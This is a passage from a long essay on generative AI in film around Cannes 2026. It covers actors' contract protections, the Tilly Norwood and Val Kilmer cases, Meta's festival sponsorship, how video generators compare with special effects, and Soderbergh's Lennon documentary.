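| Replica the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the minimum day rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a human actor would get them |
| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
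| Altering a performance without fresh consent | Allowed within what the script contained | Allowed only within a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene |
| Replica used during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The rule on scripts stops producers from rewriting a scene after filming and then citing the new script as proof that the altered performance was "scripted", which the old wording allowed. Other terms are weaker than they first appear. A producer now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but doesn't have to tell the actor the reason unless asked. The new dubbing rule applies only to films that start shooting in July 2027 or later.

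The union had expected to propose a tax on synthetic performers, known in Hollywood as the "Tilly Tax". A producer who used one would pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned, and so would save nothing on wages. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the proposal because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

The contract relies on procedure instead. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". They must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic performer is also better than a digital replica of a real actor. If they break these terms, an arbitrator can award more than the human actor's pay.

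The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the delay will deter producers. It might deter those making a television series with a studio already booked, but a film-maker who plans a year ahead can easily wait a month. The open-ended damages are probably the better deterrent, though nobody will know how large they can be until an arbitrator has decided a case.

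### What the contract leaves out

The contract gives actors very little say over whether AI is trained on their performances. If a producer licenses its films to an outside company to train a publicly available generative AI system, the producer must tell the union in writing. The union can then ask for a meeting, where the two sides may discuss payment, "if any", but actors have no right to refuse and no guaranteed share.

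Even this duty applies only to paid licences for companies outside the producer's own group. According to the agents' summary, it does not cover a studio that trains its own system on its own films. A contract with the studios also cannot bind an AI company that copies films without permission.

The definition of a synthetic performer has a gap too. It covers a character that looks like a real human performer, but not a recognisable one, and isn't voiced by a person. A computer-made character voiced by a hired actor would seem to fall outside it. The actor would get a job, but possibly a smaller one than playing the whole part.

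Moore's "probably not" is therefore fairly accurate, judging by a contract she didn't mention. Actors had much better control over copies of themselves than over software trained on their work that then competes with them.

### Two letters from Europe

The French letter is dated 23 February, three days before the César awards, France's equivalent of the Oscars. Its 4,000 signatories were actors, including Bérénice Bejo, Léa Drucker and Swann Arlaud, though a few, such as Xavier Beauvois, also direct. Adami, a society that manages performers' rights, supported it. In the same sentence, the letter calls AI a devouring hydra, the phrase it is famous for, and an extraordinarily precious tool for some professions. The actors asked politicians for a legal framework in which AI could coexist with their work and their rights, not for a ban, so they and Moore agree on more than the tone of either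 suggests.

French law also lets performers opt out of having AI trained on their performances, a protection that the American contract lacks. Adami consulted its more than 49,000 associated artists, then declared on their behalf that AI companies may not train on their performances without consent. Performers will still find it hard to discover whether a company has complied.

Follows also cites a letter to the EU, signed by 4,700 film professionals, as a sign that Europe was organising to protect itself. The *Open Letter on MEDIA and European cinema* asks the EU to preserve and enlarge MEDIA, the programme through which it funds films, cinemas and festivals. It isn't a petition about AI, which it mentions only once, in a list of pressures that includes falling cinema attendance.

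The dispute behind the letter is about money. The European Commission wants to fold MEDIA into a larger programme, AgoraEU, with a budget of €8.6 billion, and the European Parliament has suggested €10.7 billion. Business Doc Europe's *Top cinema creatives sign open letter to ‘future proof’ MEDIA support* (2026) explains that neither figure guarantees anything for film. Two of Moore's fellow jurors, Stellan Skarsgård and Laura Wandel, signed the letter. More funding might help European film-makers hire people when software would be cheaper, but it would not set any terms for the software.

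### Tilly Norwood's first film

Eline van der Velden, a former actor, unveiled the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood in 2025 after her team had made about 2,000 versions. Despite the alarm, nobody had cast Norwood in a film by the following summer, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026), a Reuters report. On 6 July 2026 van der Velden's British studio, Particle6, announced that Norwood would star in *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama. ABC13 Houston's *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) described the film as in early development. Norwood's first film role came from the company that created it, which lends some support to the studios' claim that demand was hypothetical.

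The new contract may not apply to *Misaligned*, because it binds only the producers who sign it, and a British studio making its own film need not sign. Even if the studio did sign, the contract would be hard to apply, because it restricts synthetic performers in human roles and Norwood's role isn't human. Cerrullo (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*, reported for CBS News that Norwood plays an AI being with no experience of life but with access to other people's childhoods. Crabtree-Ireland had already named a synthetic character as one of the reasons a producer might give for using a synthetic performer. A producer could avoid the rule by writing the part as a machine, though only a limited number of films can be about machines.

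Van der Velden says she wants to show that AI can make high-quality drama "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgment and time". The studio plans to employ human writers, directors and editors alongside AI specialists. That is close to what Moore recommended, and it would keep most of a film crew employed but replace the lead actor. Norwood can't win an acting Oscar, since the Academy accepts only roles that humans perform with their consent.

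### Val Kilmer and family consent

*As Deep as the Grave*, the film with a digital replica of Val Kilmer, is about two archaeologists in the American Southwest in the 1920s. The director, Coerte Voorhees, had cast Kilmer as a Catholic priest years before, but Kilmer was too ill to film his scenes. He died at 65. According to eWeek, Voorhees first completed a cut without the character and felt the gap was glaring. He then asked Kilmer's daughter Mercedes about using AI.

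SAG-AFTRA's guidance, as quoted by the Journal, requires consent from an authorised representative or the union if a performer did not consent before death. In 2024 the union sponsored a California bill to require an estate's permission for digital replicas of dead performers. The union reported that its vice-president, Jodi Long, told legislators nobody should have to fear becoming an "unpaid digital puppet" after death. The film-makers say they followed the union's guidelines. Kilmer's estate approved the replica, supplied material for it and received payment, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026).

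This is about as strong as a family's consent can be. Kilmer had accepted this part, and No Film School's *Val Kilmer Digitally Resurrected for 'As Deep as the Grave'* quotes Mercedes as saying that he was optimistic about new technology. But he had agreed to play the priest himself, which is different from agreeing to let software do it with his face. The estate was also paid for its consent, so its approval is weaker evidence of what he would have wanted than a statement from him would have been.

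Voorhees released a three-minute scene at the start of December 2026 and now expects the film to come out in 2027, a year later than planned. He compared it to the arrival of *Avatar* or *Star Wars*. Jarrod Jones called the replica a "hollow mimic" in The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026), and noted that it looks younger than Kilmer was when he died. Outlaw (2026) reports in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some* that some viewers found the scene impressive and others found it "soulless". Moore would presumably side with the second group, since by her account no software can supply what Kilmer would have brought to the part.

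Voorhees could also have hired another actor to play the priest. The consent rules protect Kilmer's name and his heirs, but not that actor. The 2026 contract allows a digital replica to count as human performance when a producer has to justify using a synthetic one. That makes sense if the replica is of a living actor who agrees to it and gets paid. When the actor is dead, the fee goes to the estate, and a living performer loses the part, as they would if the producer had cast Tilly Norwood.

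## Who owns the tools: Paul Laverty's objection and Meta's role at the festival

Paul Laverty answered after Moore at the jury's press conference. He wanted people to ask who owns the companies that make AI, and he hardly mentioned films. The festival had announced its sponsorship deal with Meta the day before.

### What Laverty said

In an answer that No Film School printed at length, Laverty told reporters to "look at the concentration of power". He gave the example of Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded the data company Palantir and who, he said, "doesn't care a toss about equality". Laverty thinks owners matter because they decide on the algorithms that affect people's lives most deeply, then assume everyone else will accept the consequences. He also complained about data centres' effect on water supplies. He wanted the technology made in a "more transparent and democratic"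 way because it is "far too important to leave it to these guys".

Two of his scripts for Ken Loach have a similar concern. Both follow men who never meet the people who designed the systems they have to use. In *I, Daniel Blake*, which won the Palme d'Or in 2016, a carpenter with a heart condition can't get benefits from a system that makes him apply online. In *Sorry We Missed You*, a delivery driver spends his days following instructions on a handheld scanner.

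Laverty is concerned with who controls the tools, whereas del Toro objects to what artists lose when software does the work, which would apply even if a charity ran the software. If an AI film one day deserved the Palme d'Or, del Toro would have to explain why his objection still held. Laverty's would be unaffected, because one company could still set the price of the tool, decide what it may depict and keep a copy of every draft.

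Laverty didn't side with Moore either. She advised film-makers to find ways to work with AI, but using an image generator usually also means working with the company that runs it, on that company's terms. Laverty asked for different people to have a say in how the technology is made, but didn't ask anyone to stop using it.

Film Stories thought Laverty was one of the only film-makers at Cannes to get beyond the usual talking points, and added an example from Hollywood. David Ellison, whose company Skydance took over Paramount in 2025, wants the studio to "embrace AI" to cut costs. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle. Film Stories expected Paramount to acquire Warner Bros. within a year, which would put two of the biggest studios under a family whose fortune comes from technology.

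### How well the argument holds up

Thiel was an odd person to name at Cannes in 2026, because although he was an early investor in Facebook, he had left Meta's board in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares that give him a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders can't overrule him. His control supports Laverty's objection better than Thiel's opinions do. Laverty also said that the owners are mostly right-wing libertarians. He didn't try to show this, and his objection doesn't depend on it, because film-makers would have no more say if Zuckerberg sold his shares to somebody whose politics Laverty liked.

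Official evidence from the news industry suggests that Meta has the kind of power he described. In July 2026 France's competition regulator, Autorité de la concurrence (2026), ordered the company to negotiate in good faith with press agencies and publishers, who have a legal right to authorise or forbid the reuse of their content. The regulator found that Meta probably holds a dominant position and has probably abused it by imposing unfair terms. These findings are interim and don't concern image generators. But if Meta has imposed unfair terms on publishers, it could well do the same to film-makers who come to depend on its tools.

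It is harder to show that technology owners already influence which films get made. In June, Amazon MGM dropped Luca Guadagnino's film about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Sarah (2026), a columnist for LaineyGossip, suspected in *Are Jeff Bezos’s fingerprints not on Amazon MGM's decision to dump Luca* that Amazon's founder had influenced the decision. Netflix and Focus Features had also passed on the film, and she attributed all three decisions to investments in AI. She may be right, but the three companies would probably also have rejected the film if it looked hard to sell, and outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

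The loudest argument about ownership at Cannes was over Canal+, a television company that French cinema relies on for money, rather than AI. Film-makers signed a petition against Vincent Bolloré, the billionaire behind the company, and audiences booed its logo at gala screenings. Maxime Saada, who runs Canal+, said he would no longer work with the people who had signed. In Festival de Cannes' *Thierry Frémaux reflects on the 79th edition in an interview with Variety* (2026), Frémaux called the petition's phrase "fascist vision" disproportionate, but said Bolloré was using his newspapers and channels for an ideological project before the next presidential election. Saada's threat shows what can happen when many people depend on one funder. Laverty's point about concentrated power applies to Canal+ as well as to AI, and film-makers had reason to worry about such power before image generators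 existed.

His point about water fits less well with the rest, because a data centre owned by a cooperative would need just as much water as one owned by Thiel. The International Bar Association's *Navigating AI’s water footprint under France’s legal and environmental framework* cites a projection that AI will need between 4.2 and 6.6 billion cubic metres of water by 2027, roughly what New Zealand uses in a year. That is under 0.2% of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide, and in France farming accounts for 61% of consumption. But shortages are local, so a new data centre can still strain a dry town's supply. Ownership matters more to where a company builds and how much it tells the neighbours, and transparency would help there.

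### What Meta did at Cannes

Meta replaced TikTok, which had been an official partner for four years running, according to the Festival de Cannes catalogue for 2025. The deal was Meta's first with the festival. In its announcement of 11 May, Meta (2026) called it a "multi-year strategic partnership" but gave neither the number of years nor the price, and the festival hasn't published them either. Meta's statement in the *Official Partners* chapter of the festival's 2026 catalogue differs slightly between languages. In English, technology "stands alongside art", while in French it puts itself at art's service.

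The company's base was Meta House at the Majestic Hotel, open from 12 to 19 May. Guests could put on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which contain a camera, and walk down a "Blue Carpet" between flashing bulbs to see what a star sees. They could also try the glasses' live translation and look at the Palme d'Or, which was on display. Meta also brought influencers to film the festival and arranged for one of them, Reece Feldman, to interview arriving stars while wearing the glasses.

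One of the products Meta promoted dubs short videos on Facebook and Instagram into nine languages, though not yet French, and moves the speaker's lips to match. Few people posting on Instagram would have hired a dubbing artist, so the tool probably takes little work from voice actors. But Meta, the festival's new sponsor, was advertising software that automates dubbing, a job Frémaux had defended on the day of the announcement.

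Meta presented *John Lennon: The Last Interview* as well as supplying software for it. The credits in The Film Verdict's review list Meta as "Technology partner", separately from the two production companies, Mishpookah Entertainment Group and Sugar23. Soderbergh said in *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in docu about John Lennon at Cannes* that Meta had offered both to provide the tools and to finish the film.

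The festival got publicity as well as money. In a statement near the end of the event, Festival de Cannes credited Meta with helping its posts reach new audiences abroad. The festival said the posts had drawn more than 337 million views since the selection was announced, an increase of over 273% on the same period in 2025. Meta may deserve only some of the credit, since France Télévisions reported that views of its own festival coverage had quadrupled. The statement's figures need some care, since it lists 1.4 trillion views for the festival's hashtag, which is more than 170 for every person alive and presumably a mistake for 1.4 billion.

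### The conflict of interest

The fashion magazine *nss* explained the objection. In April, Knobloch said the festival refused to let AI dictate its law to cinema, but a month later the festival had an AI company as a sponsor and was about to show a film made partly with that company's tools. Frémaux had also told Variety (2026) in March that AI "can be another form of piracy".

Some of the magazine's other evidence is poor. It presents the French actors' open letter as part of the indignation at the choice of Meta, but the letter came out eleven weeks before the deal was announced. It also cites the World AI Film Festival, which the Palais des Festivals hosted in April. The Palais belongs to the town of Cannes, which lends it to the film festival, so Frémaux and Knobloch may have had no say in that booking.

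Frémaux addressed sponsorship when the trade site Deadline asked whether the Meta deal would end the festival's ban on red-carpet selfies. According to NDTV, he said no and added that he doesn't deal with sponsorship. "We try to keep economic constraints separate from the artistic side", he said. As proof he mentioned *The Richest Woman in the World*, which the festival showed even though L'Oréal is a sponsor and the film is loosely inspired by a scandal in the Bettencourt family, the heirs to L'Oréal. This is decent evidence that a sponsor can't keep an embarrassing film out, but it doesn't address the worry that a sponsor like Meta might get a flattering one in.

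Meta's defenders could also point out that festivals have always had sponsors. Festival de Cannes' *They support the Festival* (2026) lists Air France as a partner for 45 years and L'Oréal for 29. An airline has little stake in how people make films, but two other partners are more comparable to Meta. Angénieux, a partner since 2013, makes lenses for film cameras, and filmmakers must have used them on many selected films. France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, is also a partner, and its logo appears on screen before films at Cannes.

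So Meta was not the first sponsor with an interest in what the festival showed. But people are asking Frémaux and Knobloch to decide whether AI belongs in cinema, which nobody is asking about lenses, and they will have to settle the festival's rules on AI during a contract with a company that sells it. If Meta's money ever influences the festival, it seems more likely to affect those rules than the choice of one documentary.

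A clause about the programme in Meta's contract could show that the company influenced the selection of Soderbergh's film, as could messages between the people who handle sponsors and the people who choose films. The dates would also help, because most of the suspicion would go away if Frémaux picked the film before the talks with Meta began. None of this is public. Over time, a pattern might appear in which films made with Meta's tools got in while similar ones made with a rival's tools did not, but it would take more than one film to show this.

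Soderbergh's selection also has an ordinary explanation. He is a former Palme d'Or winner who has often returned to Cannes, as the festival noted before the premiere, and many festivals would want a film built on Lennon's last interview. A Special Screening outside the Competition would also be a fairly modest favour to a sponsor.

The Festival de Cannes summary of the jury's press conference includes Moore's view that AI is already here but omits everything Laverty said about the people who own it. This was probably not an attempt to avoid controversy. Each juror got only a few lines, and the festival used Laverty's to report his support for Gaza and for actors who, he said, had suffered in Hollywood for speaking out.

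There is no public evidence that Meta interfered, but the company benefited even if Frémaux didn't consider it when he chose the film. It could advertise its software as part of an official selection at Cannes, and it had the Palme d'Or in its showroom. Keeping the sponsorship staff away from the selectors prevents favouritism, but sponsors still benefit from the festival's prestige, which is what they pay for. Newspapers have a similar problem when they take advertising from companies they write about, and readers accept it as long as critical articles keep appearing. The festival could show the same independence by adopting a rule on AI that Meta disliked.

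### A small studio with its own model

Much of Laverty's objection doesn't apply to a studio that can work from day to day without depending on any of these companies. Five animators could download an open-weight image model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and use it on their own office computers. Nobody else could then read their drafts, raise the price or withdraw the software halfway through a film.

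But training a model can cost a great deal, so a large company often does it. Meta has released language models for download. The animators can adjust a model they download, but they start from the company's choices and usually can't find out whose films it learned from. The French actors who complained of plundering would be no better off. The company may also decide not to release its next model. Letting everyone use a model is generous, but it isn't democratic in Laverty's sense, because the users had no say in how it was made.

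In 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Apertus handles text and can't make a film, but it shows that a public institution can build an AI model and let outsiders inspect it. Even with a similar model for video, the five animators would need Instagram, a streaming service or a studio such as Amazon MGM to reach an audience.

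A24, the independent company behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, instead announced an AI research partnership with Google in June. Nash (2026) warned in *A24's Divisive New Deal Could Lose Movie Studio Its Identity & Fans* that the studio could lose some of its fans over the deal. If a company much bigger than five animators in an office still sees a reason to work with Google, open models probably won't be enough to spread control of the technology across the industry.

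AFP's *France, SKorea warn at film summit of AI risks to creativity* (2026) reported in September that the French and South Korean governments had issued the warning to more than 200 guests, including executives from Sony Pictures and Disney. The warning doesn't give film-makers any control over the tools. The French regulator's order to Meta in July was closer to what Laverty wanted because it forced the company to bargain, but it applied to newspapers, not film.

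## Is generative AI just another special effect?

Peter Jackson told a festival audience on 13 May that AI is "no different from other special effects". If he is right, film-makers can treat image generators much as they treated computer graphics in the 1990s, and several of the objections raised at Cannes are objections to special effects in general.

### What Jackson, Soderbergh and Frémaux said

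AI was one of many topics Jackson discussed while looking back over his career. Winter Is Coming (2026) reports that he thought AI "is going to destroy the world" but did not object to it as a film-making tool. He accepted duplicating someone like Indiana Jones if the film-makers had licensed the rights from the person on screen. DW reported that he also expected some films made with AI to be great and others to be "crap".

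Jackson complained in the same talk that Andy Serkis might miss out on awards for playing Gollum because of the debate about AI, although a human gave the performance. The complaint is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is "no different" from other special effects. He evidently sees a difference between an effect that carries an actor's performance and software that generates one.

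Soderbergh made a narrower comparison before the festival, describing the AI scenes in his Lennon documentary as "essentially VFX sequences" in ArtReview's *The Interview*. The Independent's *John Lennon documentary director Steven Soderbergh defends using AI-generated scenes in film* (2026) quotes him distinguishing AI images meant to fool people from those viewers can see are AI. He put his own in the second group and said he was using them as he would use VFX. His comparison is about what the images do in the film, so it could be true even if generative AI works quite differently from VFX software.

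When a reporter asked about AI at his briefing on 11 May, Frémaux first joked that he had also heard James Cameron used special effects for *Avatar*, according to Newsday. He then became more serious. Screen Daily reports that he compared AI to an electric bike, which people can ride only if they can ride a normal one. He called *Apocalypse Now* (1979) the last "organic" film, because the audience saw exactly as many helicopters as were there. "There's a big danger that these things will turn into a lie", he said.

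Frémaux also grouped AI with digital effects, but he was uneasy about both. His history is shaky, though, because film-makers were faking things long before 1979. Jackson told the Festival de Cannes audience that *King Kong* made him want to direct when he was eight or nine. The ape in the 1933 original was a model that animators moved slightly for each frame.

### How a video generator makes a shot

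Most leading video generators use a method called diffusion. Ivy Yang (2026), in *当AI进入片场，电影开始失去幕后*, an essay for the Chinese edition of *Fast Company*, describes it as rebuilding an image out of noise, where a camera focuses light from real objects onto a sensor. Companies' designs vary, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The company gathers an enormous number of existing video clips with written descriptions. It adds random speckle, called noise, to each clip, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that no picture remains. It then trains a neural network to estimate the noise. Each attempt slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output.
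2. A user types a prompt. The software converts the words into numbers and creates a block of pure noise as long as the shot.
3. The network estimates the noise in the block, and the software removes part of it. After perhaps a few dozen rounds a moving picture has emerged. Early rounds mostly fix the layout and movement, and later ones add detail. The network works on many frames together, which helps an object look the same throughout.
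4. In many systems the network makes two estimates in each round, one with the prompt and one without. The software then exaggerates the difference: guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt). If *w* is 1, this is simply the estimate with the prompt. A higher value ties the picture more closely to the words but tends to make the results less varied and natural.
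5. The user looks at the result. New starting noise gives a different shot from the same prompt, so people often generate many, keep one, and correct it by rewording the prompt, adding reference pictures or editing part of the clip.

An effects team builds a shot from separate parts. Modellers make each object as a three-dimensional shape, and other artists paint its surface and add controls for moving it. Animators set the object's position at certain frames, and software fills in the frames between. Lighting artists place virtual lamps, and a program calculates how the light falls. A compositor combines the result with any filmed material. Because the team keeps the shapes, movements and lights separate, it can change one without changing the others. An ordinary diffusion model doesn't create separate objects, such as a rose, that an artist can turn individually.

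### A black rose, made twice

Soderbergh told the Associated Press that one of the shots he asked for starts on a black rose, becomes "a Busby Berkeley thing" and ends on a red rose. Berkeley staged dance numbers for Hollywood musicals in the 1930s and often filmed the dancers from overhead so that they formed kaleidoscopic patterns.

An effects team would first have to decide what this description leaves open, such as whether each petal becomes one dancer or several, and whether the dancers turn red together or the colour spreads from the middle. Suppose the team settles on forty petals and forty dancers. A modeller builds the rose, and an animator opens it until each petal lines up with a dancer seen from above. The dancers can be digital, or the director can hire forty people and film them from a crane. If he then wants the red to arrive half a second later, an artist delays the colour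 change by 12 frames without moving any of the petals.

With a generator, the user types the description and perhaps supplies a picture of the black rose for the first frame and the red rose for the last. The generator returns a clip with a number of petals that nobody chose. In the first attempt, the dancers may have too many arms. The fourth may be lovely but turn red too soon. If the user asks for the colour to change later, the new version may also put the dancers in different positions.

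That sort of surprise suited Soderbergh. He admitted to the Associated Press that he hadn't been very articulate with the people he was working with, and said the good part was quickly having something to respond to. Prompting was hard too, and Far Out's *Steven Soderbergh has used AI for his new John Lennon and Yoko Ono documentary* quotes his joke that "you need a Ph.D. in literature to tell it what to do". For a dream image that he couldn't describe, a tool that quickly produced rough versions may have been better than one that needed exact instructions, though it would frustrate a director who knew that there were forty petals.

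### Whose past work goes in

An effects artist asked to make a Busby Berkeley pattern would probably watch some Berkeley first. Soderbergh defends AI by comparing it to this kind of borrowing. He told ArtReview he doesn't see much difference between what the models do and what he does. He named John Schlesinger's *Sunday Bloody Sunday* as the biggest influence on his direction of *The Christophers*, and said that what he owed Schlesinger was attribution.

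A generator fails Soderbergh's own test. If a company trained it on Berkeley's musicals, those films affected its parameters, but so did a huge number of other clips, and a user has no reliable way to find out how much of the dancing rose came from Berkeley. Soderbergh can credit Berkeley because he asked for him by name, but he can't credit the photographers whose pictures were used to train the software to depict roses.

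Jackson wants film-makers to license the face of the person they show. Although he didn't take the argument this far, the same rule seems to apply to the thousands of performances used to train the software in how faces move. Scott Mann of Flawless, who sells AI tools, told the Associated Press that unlicensed generative AI is simply bad, as Newsday reports.

This difference need not be permanent. Effects companies already pay to license ready-made digital trees and cars, and an AI company could train only on footage it had paid for. Jackson's comparison would then be much fairer, though it would still be hard to credit the contributors.

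### Who decides, and how exactly

Nobody decides every detail of a conventional effects shot. For the big battles in *The Lord of the Rings*, Jackson's effects company used a program called Massive, in which each digital soldier reacted to whatever was near it, so animators didn't plan most of the sword strokes. But people had written the soldiers' rules and recorded performers' movements for them to use, and an artist who disliked one soldier could change him. Generative AI produces far more of the picture without anyone having considered it, and changing one thing at a time is harder.

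A test by the Chinese technology site 硅星人, published in 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), showed how much harder this was. It compared MiniMax H3 with Seedance 2.5, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, a day after both came out on 31 July. The testers asked for a single 15-second take in which a fox runs into a museum at midnight, meets a dinosaur skeleton coming to life and touches it with its nose. They also specified a series of camera moves. H3 produced a convincing museum but skipped most of the camera instructions. Seedance 2.5 followed the instructions but muddled the layout of the hall. Both failed another task, which called for multi-camera footage for training robots.

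There were only a handful of trials, and the two models ran through different interfaces, so the results don't establish which model is better. But an effects team largely avoids this trade-off, because once it has built the museum, the walls stay in place when the camera moves.

The tools have improved since Cannes. 杨 (2026) reports in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* that MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released on 25 November, accepts prompts of up to 20,000 characters and as many as 20 reference files. Users can also edit part of a finished clip while the software tries to preserve the framing, camera movement and performance. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that lets people edit video through conversation, and its *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* adds a way to continue a scene from where it stopped. The companies' descriptions are promotional,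 but all of them advertise control. Generators are becoming more like effects software, at least in precision.

### Who gets paid

Peter Jackson's film adaptation of *The Lord of the Rings* exists partly because an effects team needed work. In the Festival de Cannes account of his talk, Jackson recalled that he had built up an effects operation by the end of *The Frighteners* and wanted a project that would keep the team together. Whenever they had an idea, somebody said *The Lord of the Rings* had already done it, so they decided to adapt the book. Subscribing to a video generator doesn't give a director a team like this, whose jobs depend on the next film.

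Soderbergh told ArtReview that "nobody lost work" on his documentary, because he had no money to hire anyone for those scenes. In the interview that The Independent quotes, he explained that Meta stepped in because it wanted a film-maker to "stress test" its tools. He is probably right that no effects artist would have got the job. His claim is more doubtful for the film's cavemen. Netflix Junkie's *Steven Soderbergh Defends Using AI in His John Lennon Documentary* (2026), summarising a *Vanity Fair* interview, reports that he preferred AI cavemen to an actor because they would be funnier. If the report is accurate, an actor did lose work.

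Earlier effects also took work away from people. Phil Tippett had expected to animate model dinosaurs for *Jurassic Park*. When Steven Spielberg chose computer-generated ones instead, Tippett said he thought he was extinct. Spielberg kept him on to supervise how the dinosaurs moved, and the industry later hired thousands of digital artists. An ambitious film also doesn't always need a huge crew. Yang notes that *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, made for about $25 million, had a far smaller effects team than films of similar visual complexity.

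Jackson could reasonably expect this pattern to repeat. But digital effects created jobs because each shot took so much labour, and companies market AI generators as needing less. New jobs might still come if people make many more films. Film Stories observed that James Cameron and George Miller share Jackson's view, and that such veterans are less exposed to job losses. They would lose little if they were wrong about jobs, though that doesn't make them wrong about the technology.

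### Whether anything was filmed

The difference Yang stresses most is that a film used to begin with something that happened in front of a camera, however much its makers altered it afterwards, whereas a generator produces a convincing moment that never took place. But the moments in *Toy Story* never took place either. Effects artists have been making shots without photography for decades, and the black rose would have been one of them however Soderbergh made it.

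Whether an image was filmed matters more when viewers take it as evidence. Viewers won't believe that a rose turned into dancers in 1980, but a generated clip of Lennon at his kitchen table could mislead them. An effects artist could have faked such a clip too, with much more work. The Associated Press reports that the film has no deepfakes of Lennon, although an AFP article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo described Meta's images before the premiere as AI-generated video of him and Ono. Soderbergh's distinction between fooling people and openly inventing something is more useful here than Frémaux's helicopter example, which would make even painted backdrops dishonest.

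Jackson's comparison therefore best fits Soderbergh's use of AI, since a generated rose does the same job on screen as an animated one and deceives nobody. It is a poor reason to stop worrying, because people who object to AI mostly object to where the pictures come from and who no longer gets paid to make them, and in those two respects AI is least like the effects that made Jackson's name.

### James Gray on the soul

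James Gray, the director of *Paper Tiger*, was also relaxed about AI. He told the Associated Press that it could be very helpful in some cases, Newsday reported, but he doubted it would come close to mirroring "the only true infinite we know, which is the soul" in our lifetime or even our children's. He thought most young people should study the humanities and read Tolstoy.

Gray may mean that software has no inner life to express. If so, better pictures wouldn't prove him wrong, because software could make a flawless film without feeling anything. But a camera feels nothing either, and Gray still expresses something with one by choosing what to ask for and what to keep. A person could do some of that with a generator. The comparison fails for actors, because a camera pointed at Adam Driver also records whatever Driver brings to the scene, and no actor contributes to a generated face in that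 way. This matters a great deal in a family drama such as Gray's, though hardly at all in a picture of a rose.

Gray may instead mean that AI won't make films that move people as deeply as a human director's do. That is a forecast about what AI will be able to do by 2100, 74 years after the festival. He gave no reason why software should still fall short by then, beyond his own confidence in the soul.

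### The video models of autumn 2026

Soderbergh made a bolder forecast than Gray, telling the Associated Press that most jobs that matter in making a movie cannot be done by this technology and "never will be". He had been more careful with ArtReview, saying that nobody knew how things would turn out and that AI still needed a lot of human supervision. He thought that in two years people might look back on this as "a weird phase".

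OpenAI closed Sora, a prominent video generator, in the first half of 2026 because of commercial difficulties, according to 连线Insight's *三条路线、一个赛点* (2026). But its competitors kept improving. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranks models by people's choices between two unlabelled clips made from the same prompt. In June, shortly after Cannes, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared the lead with 1,211 points. The best open-weight model was 18th of 23 with 976. On the usual scale for such scores, that gap means people would choose either leader over the open-weight model about four times in five.

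gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported that an open-weight model was in the top three on quality by mid-November, in a ranking based on the same site's votes. Clips of 15 to 30 seconds and built-in sound had become standard. MAGI-2 followed within two weeks. It makes 30-second clips that can cut between several shots. 杨 reports that it ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis, while 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) reports that it ranked first.

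Other rankings give a different order. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE tests how well models turn a still image into video, and 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) published these scores from its October list:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 71.46 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 67.38 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 66.63 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | 65.79 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 64.63 |
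| Kling V3 Pro | Kuaishou | 64.06 |

SuperCLUE scores a model zero when a time limit or a rule against showing real people prevents it from producing a result, which lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5 and Google's model. In a blind vote run by the website Arena in November, Seedance 2.0 came sixth and its successor seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A film-maker choosing a tool would learn more from trying her own shot on three of the models than from any of these rankings.

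None of the rankings tests whether a model can make a film. Soderbergh's documentary runs for 97 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta’s AI in his Lennon documentary. Critics hated it*. That is equivalent to 194 clips of 30 seconds. In a drama of that length, a character who appeared throughout would need to keep the same face and coat, and act as if she remembered earlier events. A person would still have to catch any inconsistencies. But the models gained longer clips, finer editing and cuts between shots within months of his interview, so it was reckless to say "never" about technology changing that fast.

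His claim is easier to defend if "jobs that matter" means deciding what a film is about and recognising the right image when it appears. It is then close to true by definition, but it applies to very few people. Soderbergh would keep his job, but most people credited on a film do other work.

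## Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon film and how it was received

*John Lennon: The Last Interview* runs for 97 minutes, and AI generated the pictures for just under ten of them. For most of the rest, viewers hear Lennon and Yoko Ono talking, or one of their songs, while old photographs are shown. Critics at Cannes disagreed about the film, but most of them disliked the AI.

### The conversation and the film

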